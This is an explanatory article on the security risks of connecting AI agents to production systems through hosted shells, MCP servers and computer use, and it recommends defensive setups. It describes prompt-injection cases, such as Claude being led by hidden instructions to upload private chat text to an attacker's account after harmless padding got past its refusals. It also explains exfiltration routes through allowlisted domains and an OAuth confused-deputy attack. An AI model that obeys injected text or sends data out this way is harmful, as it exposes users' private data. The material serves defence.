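# Security risks of giving AI agents a hosted shell or MCP connections to production systems

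## What are a hosted shell, an MCP connection and computer use?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model requests an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. Developers can give an agent access to a company's computers or records in several ways. A hosted shell is a command line where the model can execute commands inside a container, a closed-off environment on a server that the model's provider runs. An MCP connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a program offer the model a list of named operations, usually on another system such as an order database. Computer use lets the model control a browser or desktop, either through screenshots, clicks and typing or through code.

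A hosted shell, an MCP connection and computer use all carry security risks because agents make mistakes and read text written by strangers, some of whom want to control what the agents do. How much damage results depends on what the agents can access.

### One task through the agent loop

Suppose a customer emails an online shop to complain that a parcel is late, and an employee asks an agent to find the order and draft a reply.

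The model's context is all the text and images it receives when it produces its next step. Here the context first contains the employee's request, the shop's standing instructions, the customer's email and a description of each available tool. It doesn't yet include the customer's order, so the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and gives its details. This call is a search for orders under the customer's email address.

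The search has not run yet. A model can only propose a tool call, not execute it, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) stresses in its description of the service OpenAI sells to developers. Other software has to pick up the request, run it and return the output. OpenAI's developer guide, *Architecture*, calls the software that runs this loop the "harness". In the shop's case, the harness passes the search on and adds the order record, with its tracking number, to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and outputs a second call, for the parcel's location. The harness adds the answer (a depot two towns away, since Tuesday) to the context too. On the third pass, the model writes the draft and requests nothing more, so the loop stops.

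The employee typed one request, and nobody at the shop chose the two lookups. This is normal. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, defines the "agent loop" as the repetition of tool requests and results without user input. Each request depends on the whole context, which by the second pass included words from the employee, the customer and the database. Different words from any of them could have led to a different tool call. Real jobs also run much longer than this one. Xu and colleagues describe sessions that fill the context, so that the service has to compress the earlier part, and steps in which the model proposes several commands at once and the service runs them in parallel.

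### The same task by shell, by MCP tool and by screen

With a hosted shell, the developer might load an export of recent orders into the container. Xu and colleagues recommend putting such data there in files or a small database, so that the model can read only the rows it needs. The model outputs a command to search the export for the customer's address, then one to calculate how many days late the parcel is, then one to write the draft to a file. If the container has network access, another command could query the carrier.

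None of this is specific to orders. The command line that searches a file can also delete it, install a program or send the file to another server, as far as the container's settings allow. OpenAI's older code interpreter ran only Python, whereas the shell can run programs in other languages and start a web server, so a single tool call may contain a whole program. Xu and colleagues warn that a container with unrestricted internet access can expose information to outside websites, touch sensitive internal systems by accident and make leaked credentials harder to guard against. (A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system.)

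An MCP connection gives the model a list of tools it can call. The shop, or the company that makes its order software, runs an MCP server, the program that provides these tools. The server might have separate tools for finding orders by email address, returning a parcel's location and saving a draft reply. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which defines the arguments it accepts and their types. The harness fetches these definitions and puts them in the model's context. To use a tool, the model outputs its name and arguments, and the server runs the operation and returns the result. If the server has no refund tool, the agent cannot issue a refund through that connection.

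This is a real advantage, though people can overrate it. A schema can require that an order number be a whole number, but it cannot establish that the order belongs to the customer who complained. The server's author also decides how narrow the tools are. A server may offer a tool that runs any database query the model writes, which makes the connection about as broad as a shell for everything in that database.

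With computer use, the agent gets a browser, perhaps one already logged in to the shop's order page, so it needs no menu or export. The model receives a screenshot and outputs an action, such as a left click at specific screen coordinates. Software carries out the action and adds a new screenshot to the context. The model can search for the customer, read the record, switch to the mail window and type the draft. In another version, which OpenAI recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model, the model writes short scripts that operate the browser or desktop, and one script can combine many clicks.

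OpenAI's guide includes a practice exercise similar to the shop's job. The model opens a made-up parcel page for order 1042 and clicks once to reveal the locker number and pickup code. The sample program permits only screenshots and a left click on that one control, and it blocks every page request. On a working order page, the refund and cancel buttons may be close to the tracking number, and the login usually gives access to all of them. Everything visible also enters the model's context, including other customers' names and any pop-up messages. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, even before anyone presses "send".

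A developer can combine the three routes by giving one agent a shell, several MCP connections and a browser, or by wrapping browser controls as MCP tools. The routes can also run in different places. According to OpenAI, the harness can call remote MCP tools directly, without a container, so blocking the container's network access does not necessarily stop the agent from reaching remote systems.

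### Where MCP came from

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says it was meant to remove the need for a separate custom connection between each data source and each AI product. With a shared protocol, the maker of an order system writes one server, and any compatible application can use it. At launch, Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and other systems.

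Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) listed Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it by then, and put the number of active servers at 10,000. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, up from about 97 million in December 2025. Automated builds probably account for a good share of those downloads, so the total is a poor measure of how many people use MCP. The directory of servers for Claude is a better sign. By July 2026 it had over 950 entries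 that millions of people used daily, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

In MCP, the application that contains the agent is called the host. The host creates one client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the full conversation stays with the host, so the server for the order database receives the arguments of calls made to it, but not the employee's chat or the results from the mail server.

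That separation holds between servers but not inside the model's context, which contains both the order record and the customer's email. The model can copy text from one server's result into the arguments of a call to another. The shop needs this to get tracking details into the draft, but the same copying can also send private data somewhere nobody intended. The permissions a server uses to answer a call depend on the token it holds or receives.

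### Why a production system changes the stakes

A production system is a live system that real customers or operations depend on. Most software teams also keep test copies with invented records. If an agent goes wrong in a test copy of the shop's database, any refund it issues moves no money, any address it leaks is fake, and a developer can restore the copy in minutes.

The same tool call reads real people's addresses when it runs against the live database. Some effects are hard to undo. A backup may restore a deleted record, but it can't recall an email or retrieve a customer's address from whoever now has it. Live credentials add to the risk because they often give more access than the task needs. The login that lets an agent read one late order may let it read every order, and an employee's account may also give it access to the mail system and accounting records.

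MCP servers on one workstation can reach many systems. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator's workstation in the lab of Corelight, a network security company, where MCP servers had access to the firewall, the system that collects security logs and nine other management systems, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week. This count comes from a single machine at a firm that works on these tools, so it isn't an average. MCP servers often hold the user's own credentials, and in this case the user was a security administrator.

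Companies connect agents to live systems, and not only to read data. In statements that the Model Context Protocol project published with its July 2026 release, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, said agents account for nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, which hosts databases, welcomed a new feature because it lets Supabase's tools prompt the user before running a query that would delete data.

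Whether a system counts as "test" or "production" depends on what it holds and what it connects to, whatever its label. A test copy that contains last month's real customer records or a working key to the live database carries much of the live system's risk.

### Prompt injection, exfiltration and least privilege

Suppose the customer's email contains, below the complaint, a few lines asking the agent to look up other customers and include their details in the reply. The employee didn't write those lines, but they are in the model's context. If the model acts on them, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides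 a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. Security writers often call such cases "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process.

Attackers often want exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. In an example from OpenAI, a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer in the company's records and put that customer's email address into a URL. When the agent fetches the URL, whoever runs the site receives the email address. The records tool in this example is read-only, which protects the records from changes but doesn't keep them secret, because the agent can send the data out with a different tool.

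A model can follow instructions from the wrong source, a problem similar to SQL injection in older software. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, such as the box for a name, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents of the name box as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent way to separate the two, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the employee's request and the customer's email.

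Developers mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and companies train models to give the user's text more authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much these labels count inside the model. It put identical neutral text under different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. It then applied the probe to messages that real users had written to chatbots, relabelled as tool output. In four openly available models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probe gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of coming from the user and never more than a 20% probability of coming from a tool, so how the text sounded outweighed its label. The size of the effect may differ in the largest commercial systems. Agents also obeyed an injected command more often when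 the probe rated it as more likely to be the user's words.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), the first attempt to measure this separation, covered nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for it.

 

Researchers have since tried to build such a mechanism into models. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architectural change that rotates the numerical representation of data, so that the model encodes the same word differently in an instruction and in a document. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, which suggests that the weakness is not inevitable, but the change does not guarantee separation.

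Commercial developers mostly rely on training and filters. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injected instructions and runs classifiers over screenshots and other tool results to flag suspicious ones. It still warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands it finds in content, even against the user's instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers prevented SQL injection, though *ASIDE* gives some reason to think this forecast could be wrong. Either way, for someone connecting an agent to a live order database this year, some injections will get through.

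David C therefore advises assuming that an attacker who can get text in front of the model may end up using its tools directly, and asking what the worst result would be. That depends on how well the system applies least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. To answer the late-parcel email, the agent has to read one customer's orders, look up one parcel and save a draft. It doesn't need to see other customers' details, issue refunds or send the reply. An agent with only the access it needs can still follow the instructions hidden in the email, but it has no other customers' details to put in the draft.

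## What can a model reach from a hosted shell?

A model with a hosted shell can reach everything in the shell's container and any outside address that the container's network settings allow. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google chose different defaults for those settings, so the late-parcel job could run with no internet access on one service and unrestricted access on another.

### Inside OpenAI's hosted shell

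When a developer lists the shell among the tools in a request, OpenAI starts a container for that request. The developer can instead create the container beforehand, with a chosen memory limit and expiry time, and refer to it by ID. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, the container runs Debian Linux and comes with Python, Java and four other programming languages.

Commands run without sudo, the Linux command that gives a user an administrator's powers. This limits what the model can change in the operating system, but it does little to protect the shop's data. With an ordinary account, the model can still read the order export, rewrite it or run any program on it.

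By default, the container has no outbound network access. To allow some, an administrator first sets an allowlist, which lists the only domains the organisation's containers may reach. In each request, the developer must then name the domains that job needs, all of which must be on the organisation's list. Suppose the shop's administrator has approved the parcel carrier's site and PyPI, the public library of Python packages. If a request names only the carrier's site, the container can't reach PyPI. If the request also names an unapproved mapping service, it fails. *Shell + Skills + Compaction* (Guo, 2026) recommends a small, stable list for the organisation and an even smaller one for each job.

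According to OpenAI's *Containers*, the technical reference for the service, a network policy has one field for its mode and another for the permitted domains. A developer can't use it to allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads, or to allow the shop's account on that site while blocking all others.

A container can persist after the request that started it ends. Later requests that use the same container ID can access the files as earlier requests left them, until the container expires or the developer deletes it. In OpenAI's example, the container expires after 20 minutes of inactivity.

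### Different defaults at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft offers nearly the same tool through Azure, with stricter network limits. Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* states that hosted containers have no outbound network access and describes no setting to enable it.

Each environment for Google's managed agents has unrestricted outbound network access unless the developer sets an allowlist or disables the network, according to Google's *Environments in Managed Agents*. OpenAI's newer Agents API has the same default. In this service, OpenAI runs the agent loop and can supply a container, which it calls a sandbox. A developer who moves a job from OpenAI's hosted shell to the Agents API and keeps the defaults therefore goes from no internet access to unrestricted access.

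| Environment | Outbound network by default | How long files stay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hosted shell | None | Until the container expires or the developer deletes it |
| OpenAI Agents API sandbox | Unrestricted | OpenAI may delete the sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals |
| Azure hosted shell | None | The session ends after 20 idle minutes; Azure deletes the container an hour after creation |
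| Google managed agents | Unrestricted | The environment stops after 15 idle minutes; Google keeps it for 7 days after its last use |

An allowlist in the settings doesn't necessarily limit network access. Several of Google's examples list GitHub and then add an asterisk, which matches every domain. Google uses such a list only to determine which requests should carry a GitHub credential, and requests to all other domains still go through.

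The restricted mode of OpenAI's Agents API accepts up to 100 exact host names but no wildcards. Subdomains and redirect destinations need their own entries. Developers currently can't use this mode with stdio servers, which are MCP servers that start as processes inside the sandbox, because OpenAI requires full network access for them.

### A shell on the developer's own machine

Developers can also have their own software run the model's commands and send back the output. OpenAI suggests this local mode for teams that need their existing internal tools. The commands then have the same permissions as the account that runs the software. On a laptop, they may be able to reach saved keys, source code and the company's network.

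Microsoft's sample program for running a model's shell commands passes each command to the operating system and stops it if it runs longer than 60 seconds. The program doesn't check what the command does or confine it. The guide that includes the sample tells developers always to sandbox execution, so anyone who copies the sample has to add a sandbox.

The Agents API has a similar option. According to OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the developer runs a program called the executor on a laptop, container or remote machine, where it carries out commands for the harness at OpenAI. The executor opens the connection to OpenAI, so the developer's company doesn't have to let incoming connections through its firewall. This doesn't protect the machine, because the commands arrive over that same connection.

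The executor needs a key to connect, and any code the model writes can read that key. OpenAI therefore restricts the key to connecting environments. The application's main key, which can start sessions and run models, should stay outside the machine. A thief could perhaps still use a stolen executor key to connect a computer in place of the real one. OpenAI advises developers to keep the executor key out of logs and replace it when needed.

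An agent that runs commands on a developer's unprotected laptop can read the credentials stored there. In August 2025, someone published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, that searched for credentials on the computers that installed them. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, counted 2,349 credentials from 1,079 systems, and more than 1,100 of those credentials still worked.

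Coding agents often come with some protection, but developers need to check what it covers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for shell commands that is off by default. Anthropic warns that even when the sandbox is on, the agent's file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it, and those servers have the user's full access. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine puts the shell commands, file tools and local MCP servers behind one boundary.

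### How a proxy keeps secrets from the model

Suppose the carrier's tracking service requires a key. If the shop stores it in the container as an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up, code the model writes can look it up too. Keeping the key in a password vault doesn't prevent this if the shop then copies it into the container, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out.

OpenAI's hosted shell has a feature called `domain_secrets` that keeps the real key out of the container. The developer supplies the carrier's domain, a name such as `API_KEY` and the real value. Inside the container, the name refers only to a placeholder, which the agent includes in its requests to the carrier. These requests pass through a sidecar, a separate program beside the container that handles all its outgoing traffic. The sidecar replaces the placeholder with the real key only if the developer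 approved the destination for that key. If an injected instruction makes the agent print the key or send it to another site, the attacker gets a useless placeholder.

The Agents API keeps one list of hosts the sandbox may connect to and another of hosts that may receive a particular secret. The shop can therefore let the agent read a public weather site without sending that site the carrier's key. The placeholder is replaced with the real key only in the header of an encrypted web request. Code can't use the placeholder to sign a document, for example, so OpenAI recommends keeping a signing key in the developer's application and offering signing as a tool. Deleting a stored secret after a leak doesn't cancel it at the carrier or stop a running session.

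Developers who run their own machines have to arrange this themselves. OpenAI advises them to use a credential broker, a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds secrets to approved requests. Google's version is an egress proxy, which handles outgoing traffic and adds the credential to requests for a matching domain, so the sandbox doesn't need to hold even a placeholder credential.

A broker takes some work to build because programs usually encrypt web requests before they leave the container. Anthropic explains that a proxy that only forwards encrypted traffic can't add a key to it. The proxy has to decrypt the request, change it and encrypt it again, and the container has to trust the proxy's certificate. Anthropic also describes a simpler option for some services, a tool that makes authenticated calls for the agent from outside the container.

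Some websites repeat a request's headers in their replies, which could send the real key back into the container unless the proxy also filters replies. OpenAI's example for `domain_secrets` calls one such site, the test service httpbin.org, with a dummy secret. OpenAI promises that raw values don't appear in the model's context but doesn't explain how it handles replies that contain them. Developers can test this with a dummy secret before they trust the feature with a live key.

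### What an agent can do with a key it can't see

Hiding a key protects it from theft but not from misuse. The sidecar checks where a request is going but cannot determine whether the employee wanted it. If the carrier's key allows cancelling deliveries as well as tracking them, the agent can do both. Google warns that an agent may use any credential it can access, and tells developers to provide only those whose full scope they are willing to grant.

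*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026), a worked example for Google's service, connects an agent to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and keeps the real token out of the sandbox. The token can read and write code, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to code) in the repositories the developer selects. An attacker who gains control of the agent can't copy the token, but can make the agent use it to push bad code or read a private repository. The example also leaves the asterisk in its allowlist, so the agent could send the private code to any site. It notes that developers can restrict the list further, and recommends limiting the token to the repositories the agent needs.

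For the late parcel, a key that can only look up tracking numbers would be better, if the carrier offers one. If it doesn't, the shop can put its own small service in front of the carrier and have it accept only tracking requests.

### Files that stay for the next task

Proxies protect keys but not ordinary files in the container. If the shop loads an export of all recent orders to answer one customer's email, the agent can read everyone's orders. The shop's software could instead select that customer's orders before the container starts and load only those. A folder of source code may also contain forgotten credentials.

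Reusing a container across tasks undoes some of these precautions. If an agent handles two customers' complaints in the same container, the first customer's records may still be there when it reads the second customer's email. Instructions injected into that email can direct the agent to those records, even though they have nothing to do with its current task. An injected email could also lead the agent to alter a script that it runs again in a later task, after the email itself has left the context.

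Vendors have reasons to encourage reusing an environment. Guo recommends it for jobs with several steps because installed packages and intermediate files remain available. Google suggests asking the agent to install what it needs and then reusing the environment, which can remain available for a week. Reuse is sensible within one job, but it's a poor choice for an agent processing a queue of emails from strangers.

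OpenAI's Agents API lets a developer save a template that lists the packages and settings. Each new session then starts in a fresh workspace built from that template, with nothing left over from earlier sessions. Later requests can't allow more network access than the template does. With the hosted shell, the shop can create one container for each customer email and delete it when the draft is ready.

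### Allowed domains as a way out

An attacker can benefit from private files an agent has read only if the agent can send them somewhere. Anthropic warns that any setup with outbound access can leak data the agent can read. An allowlist only reduces the number of places that data can go. If a permitted site accepts content from the public, the attacker can open an account there and have the agent send the data to it.

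Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how a researcher got Claude to leak private chat text in October 2025. Claude was running under a default setting called "Package managers only", which also allowed access to Anthropic's own API, where customers can upload files. The researcher hid instructions in a document and asked Claude to summarise it. Claude followed the instructions, saved the text to a file and uploaded it to the researcher's Anthropic account, using a key they contained. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude refused later attempts until the researcher mixed a lot of harmless code into the instructions.

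Anthropic closed the researcher's report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake. The same route worked in January 2026 against Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work in a folder on the user's computer. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in that demonstration the agent uploaded any files it could see to the attacker's account.

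These attacks sent data to Anthropic using the attacker's own key. A filter that checks only domain names can't distinguish the attacker's account from the victim's. The researcher proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would close this route.

Limiting the type of request also helps. In Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent, a developer can allow only web methods meant for reading and block those that send or change data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a leak that this would prevent, in which the agent follows instructions in a GitHub issue and runs a command that posts part of the code's history to an outside server. The hosted shell's network policy has no such option. Even a read request can carry data in its web address. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) notes that an attacker can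 collect data this way through a Google Forms link if the allowlist includes docs.google.com.

PromptArmor, a security company, suggests checking whether an outsider could receive data through each domain on the allowlist. Broad wildcards usually fail this check. For example, a developer who wants one Amazon storage folder may allow every address ending in amazonaws.com, but any Amazon customer can create an address there.

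### An allowlist of three domains

OpenAI's example network setting for the hosted shell lists pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org and github.com. In the example, the agent installs two Python packages, then fetches and summarises some software release pages. If the container also held a shop's order export, and one of the release pages contained instructions injected by an attacker, could the attacker receive the orders?

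Python's installer finds packages through **pypi.org**. People publish them through a different host, upload.pypi.org, according to PyPI's *Upload API*. If the filter matches hostnames exactly, allowing pypi.org doesn't allow uploads. The Agents API works this way, and so does the version of the shell tool built by OpenRouter, another provider. OpenAI's guide to the hosted shell doesn't specify how its filter matches names, so a developer should check that the container can't reach upload.pypi.org. If it can, a capable agent could publish malware. In an Anthropic evaluation that Sophos describes, Claude registered an account and published malware on the real registry, and 15 systems downloaded it.

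**files.pythonhosted.org** hosts the package files that the installer downloads. A normal download can't upload the order export to this host, but it can reveal information through public download records. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* describes a public dataset that records the package, version and time of each download. In principle, an attacker could publish 16 versions of a package and have the agent encode a message in the versions it downloads. Each download would carry four bits, so a six-digit pickup code would take five downloads, while a one-megabyte export would take two million. The channel could leak a short secret but is far too slow for the export, and the risk is remote for most companies.

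**github.com** fails the check because anyone can open an account and create a repository, and an agent with the attacker's token can push files to it. Leaving api.github.com off the allowlist doesn't prevent this, because pushes go to github.com. The Nx attackers placed stolen credentials in more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories. Anthropic names github.com as an example of a broad domain that may allow exfiltration. It's also on the ready-made list of common domains that OpenAI offers for Codex cloud, and PromptArmor found several ways to exfiltrate data through domains on that list.

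The shop could remove github.com and have its own software download the release pages into the container before the agent starts, when packages can also be installed. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud works roughly like this by default, with a setup phase that can install packages online and an agent phase that runs offline.

The orders are easier to remove, though, since summarising release pages doesn't require them. With only public pages in the container, a push to an attacker's repository would reveal very little. The shop can do its order work in a second container with no network access. Instructions hidden in a customer's email could still mislead the agent there. The agent couldn't send the orders out through the container, but it might be able to through a remote MCP tool.

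## Whose authority does a model use when it calls an MCP server?

A model has no account on the shop's order database, so when it calls an MCP tool, other software attaches a credential. The systems behind the tool then allow whatever that credential permits. The credential may belong to the employee who asked for the reply or to a service account (an account for a program), which every employee's calls may share. Either way, the credential can't show whether the employee wanted the call or a line in a customer's email prompted it.

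### One order lookup, four credentials

Suppose the shop builds a support application on OpenAI's Agents API and connects it to an MCP server in front of the live order database. When an employee signs in, the application checks their company login, then uses its own API key to open a session with OpenAI. OpenAI checks this key, which identifies the shop's project and not the employee.

The model outputs a call to the order search tool, with the customer's email address as the argument. The harness sends the call to the MCP server with an access token, which the server checks. This token may represent the employee or only the application, depending on how the shop obtained it. The server then logs in to the database with another credential and runs the query.

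The employee's identity can therefore be lost after the first check. If the token represents only the application, the MCP server can't identify the employee making the request. The database can't identify the employee either if the server uses one database login for all its work.

MCP has rules for the token but not for the server's database login. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) explains that the specification leaves this connection to each server's developer. For example, a server may read an API key from an environment variable, and that key limits what data the server can fetch, whoever is asking. A shop could follow every rule in the specification and still have its server log in to the database as an administrator.

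### What an OAuth token permits

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July 2026, sets the current rules for the token. Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that use it over the web should follow OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without the password. Stdio servers should instead take their credentials from the environment.

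In OAuth, the authorization server signs the user in and issues tokens, which the MCP server accepts or rejects. The Agentic AI Foundation says the authorization server establishes who the user is and what they have granted, while the MCP server also enforces its own local policy.

The client's first request carries no token, so the MCP server rejects it and directs the client to the authorization server. The client opens that server's sign-in page in a browser. The employee signs in and approves access, and the authorization server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for a token. The client must also present a secret it created at the start, so someone who intercepts only the code can't exchange it for a token. The client then attaches the token to every request.

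Each token has an audience, the server it is meant for. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client must name the MCP server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for anything else. The mail server should therefore reject a stolen token for the order server. This protection can fail if the authorization server ignores the name the client sends, as some do. The shop can test its setup by sending the order server a valid token for a different service and confirming that the server refuses it.

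A token also has scopes, which specify the kinds of operation it permits. The order server might define one scope for reading orders and another for issuing refunds. If an agent with a read-only token calls the refund tool, the server should reject the call and name the missing scope. The client can then request a new token that includes it, and the employee may have to approve again.

Scopes tend to accumulate because a client that needs one more requests it together with all those it requested before. A long-running agent's token can therefore keep permissions after the task that needed them ends. If the server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. According to the Model Context Protocol project's 2025 revision, this is because general-purpose clients usually don't know enough about a server to choose. The project intends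 that list to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a server's developer can put anything on it.

Even a small set of scopes may be too broad. OpenAI's older built-in Gmail connector has six read-only tools, but five of them require the `gmail.modify` scope, which also covers changes to the mailbox. The agent can't change anything with these tools, but someone who stole the token could. A scope for reading orders also doesn't usually specify whose orders, so the MCP server or the database has to enforce that.

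### Three routes in OpenAI's Agents API

OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes three ways to connect an MCP server to an agent. OpenAI's service can call the server over HTTP, the agent's environment can call it over HTTP, or the environment can start it as a stdio process. Secure MCP Tunnel, a separate OpenAI product, is a fourth option for servers inside a private network. Its guide names ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API among the products that can use it, but not the Agents API, so a developer would need to confirm that the Agents API works with it before relying on it.

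| Route | Who can read the credential | Network limits |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP from OpenAI | OpenAI and the MCP server, but not code in the agent's environment | OpenAI must be able to reach the server; the environment's network policy doesn't apply |
| HTTP from the environment | The MCP server, and possibly code in the environment unless a proxy outside it adds the credential | The environment's network policy or the company's firewall |
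| Stdio process | Any code in the environment | Full outbound access if OpenAI hosts the environment; the company's firewall if the company does |
| Secure MCP Tunnel | OpenAI relays any token in the call; the server's database login stays on the company's side | The company's host needs outbound HTTPS to OpenAI and access to the private server |

When OpenAI sends the HTTP requests to the MCP server, which is the default, the application can supply a token for a single session or store one in a vault, which holds credentials outside the agent's instructions and configuration. OpenAI ties each MCP credential in the vault to one server's address and never returns the secret to the application. If the application also stores a refresh token, OpenAI uses it to get a new access token when the old one expires, so an employee's approval on Monday can still give an agent access weeks later. With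 the Responses API, OpenAI doesn't store the token, so the application has to send it with every request.

The application also chooses which vault to attach to each session. OpenAI's example records a user's ID in the vault's metadata, but the developer still has to match that ID to the person who signed in. If a bug attaches one employee's vault to another's session, the agent works with the wrong person's rights. The MCP server would receive a valid token, so it would not detect the mistake.

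Connecting over HTTP from the environment suits an MCP server on a private network. Vaults don't work with this method, so the developer either puts a token in the session's settings or has a trusted proxy add it. OpenAI encrypts a token in the settings and leaves it out of the session details it returns. But OpenAI doesn't promise that code in the environment can't read the token, and it warns generally that such code can use any credentials available there, so the proxy is safer for a production server.

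One setting determines whether an HTTP connection to an MCP server starts in the environment. If the developer leaves it out, OpenAI makes the connection, and the environment's network restrictions don't apply. The developer would notice the omission if the server were private, because it would be unreachable, but a public server would work normally.

### Stdio servers and open networks

A stdio server and its client don't communicate over the web, and usually no token passes between them. The server needs a credential for the system it connects to, such as a database password. In the Agents API, the developer puts this credential in an environment variable, which any code in the environment can read.

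This can mean that the server's tools no longer limit what the agent can do. Suppose the order server's only tool looks up a single order. An agent with a shell could read the database password and, if the network allows, connect to the database directly and run any query the password permits. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting, which limits the MCP tools an agent can discover and call, wouldn't prevent this because the agent would no longer be using those tools.

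When OpenAI hosts the environment, the network allows connections at least to databases that accept them from the internet, because hosted stdio servers can't use OpenAI's disabled or restricted network policies. OpenAI's guide to hosted sandboxes describes full network access as a current requirement, so developers should check whether it still applies.

While a hosted environment has open internet access, agent code can read a stdio server's credential and send it out. That risk is acceptable for a server that searches public documentation, but the environment is a poor place for a live database password. The shop could run the same server on another machine and connect over HTTP, or host the environment behind its own firewall. In the second case, agent code can still read the password, but the firewall can limit where the agent sends it.

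### Secure MCP Tunnel

Many companies keep their MCP servers inside networks that block connections from outside. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes how OpenAI's products can call such a server without giving it a public address. The company runs a small program, `tunnel-client`, on a machine that can already reach the server. The program repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting requests, passes each one to the server and returns the answer. *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* (Kurylenko, 2026) presents the tunnel as narrower than a VPN, which would connect whole networks, and notes that companies can inspect the program's source code.

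`tunnel-client` authenticates to OpenAI with its own API key, which needs permission to use tunnels, and an administrator decides which organisations and ChatGPT workspaces can use each tunnel. These settings control who can send requests through the tunnel, but the MCP server still has to check which orders a particular employee may see.

Some internal systems don't authenticate callers, because their developers assumed that anyone on the private network was an employee. The tunnel makes this assumption unsafe. Its requests come from inside the company's network, so these systems would answer them even if text in a stranger's email led to them. The same applies to Harpoon, a `tunnel-client` feature that lets agents call ordinary web APIs inside the network. The company restricts callers to a list of permitted targets and methods, but a target that accepts requests from every internal machine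 will also accept Harpoon's.

The tunnel improves on a hosted stdio server in one respect, because `tunnel-client` can start the stdio server on the company's own machine. This keeps the database password away from code in a container at OpenAI. The protection disappears if the agent also has a shell on that machine, as a coding agent on a developer's laptop often does.

OAuth works through the tunnel, and the client can use the tunnel to find out how to authenticate to the MCP server. But the tunnel doesn't automatically make the authorization server reachable, a limit Kurylenko calls intentional. If the company's login system is also private, sign-in may fail even though the MCP server responds, and a developer in a hurry might be tempted to remove the login.

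The tunnel's usage limits give little protection against data theft. By default, one application can send 600 requests a minute through a tunnel, and each response can be up to 10 mebibytes, so in theory almost 6 gibibytes could leave the network every minute. OpenAI describes these limits as protection for its service.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on their behalf. MCP's version involves a proxy server, which passes agents' requests to another company's service. Suppose a software firm runs a proxy for the parcel carrier. The firm has registered the proxy with the carrier's login system once, under a single client ID, and uses that ID for every agent that connects. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that would work as follows:

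1. An employee connects the shop's agent to the proxy, signs in to the carrier and approves access. The carrier's login page saves a cookie in the employee's browser, which records that this person has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers another program with the proxy, which accepts new clients automatically. The attacker gives an address on their own website as the place to send the result of a sign-in.
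3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a sign-in for this program.
4. The employee clicks the link. The carrier's login page finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
5. The carrier sends an authorization code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a carrier token. The proxy then creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy and can use the carrier's service as the employee.

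The attacker never learns the employee's password, and the attack doesn't involve a model. The employee meant to approve one agent, but the carrier recorded approval for the proxy and everything behind it.

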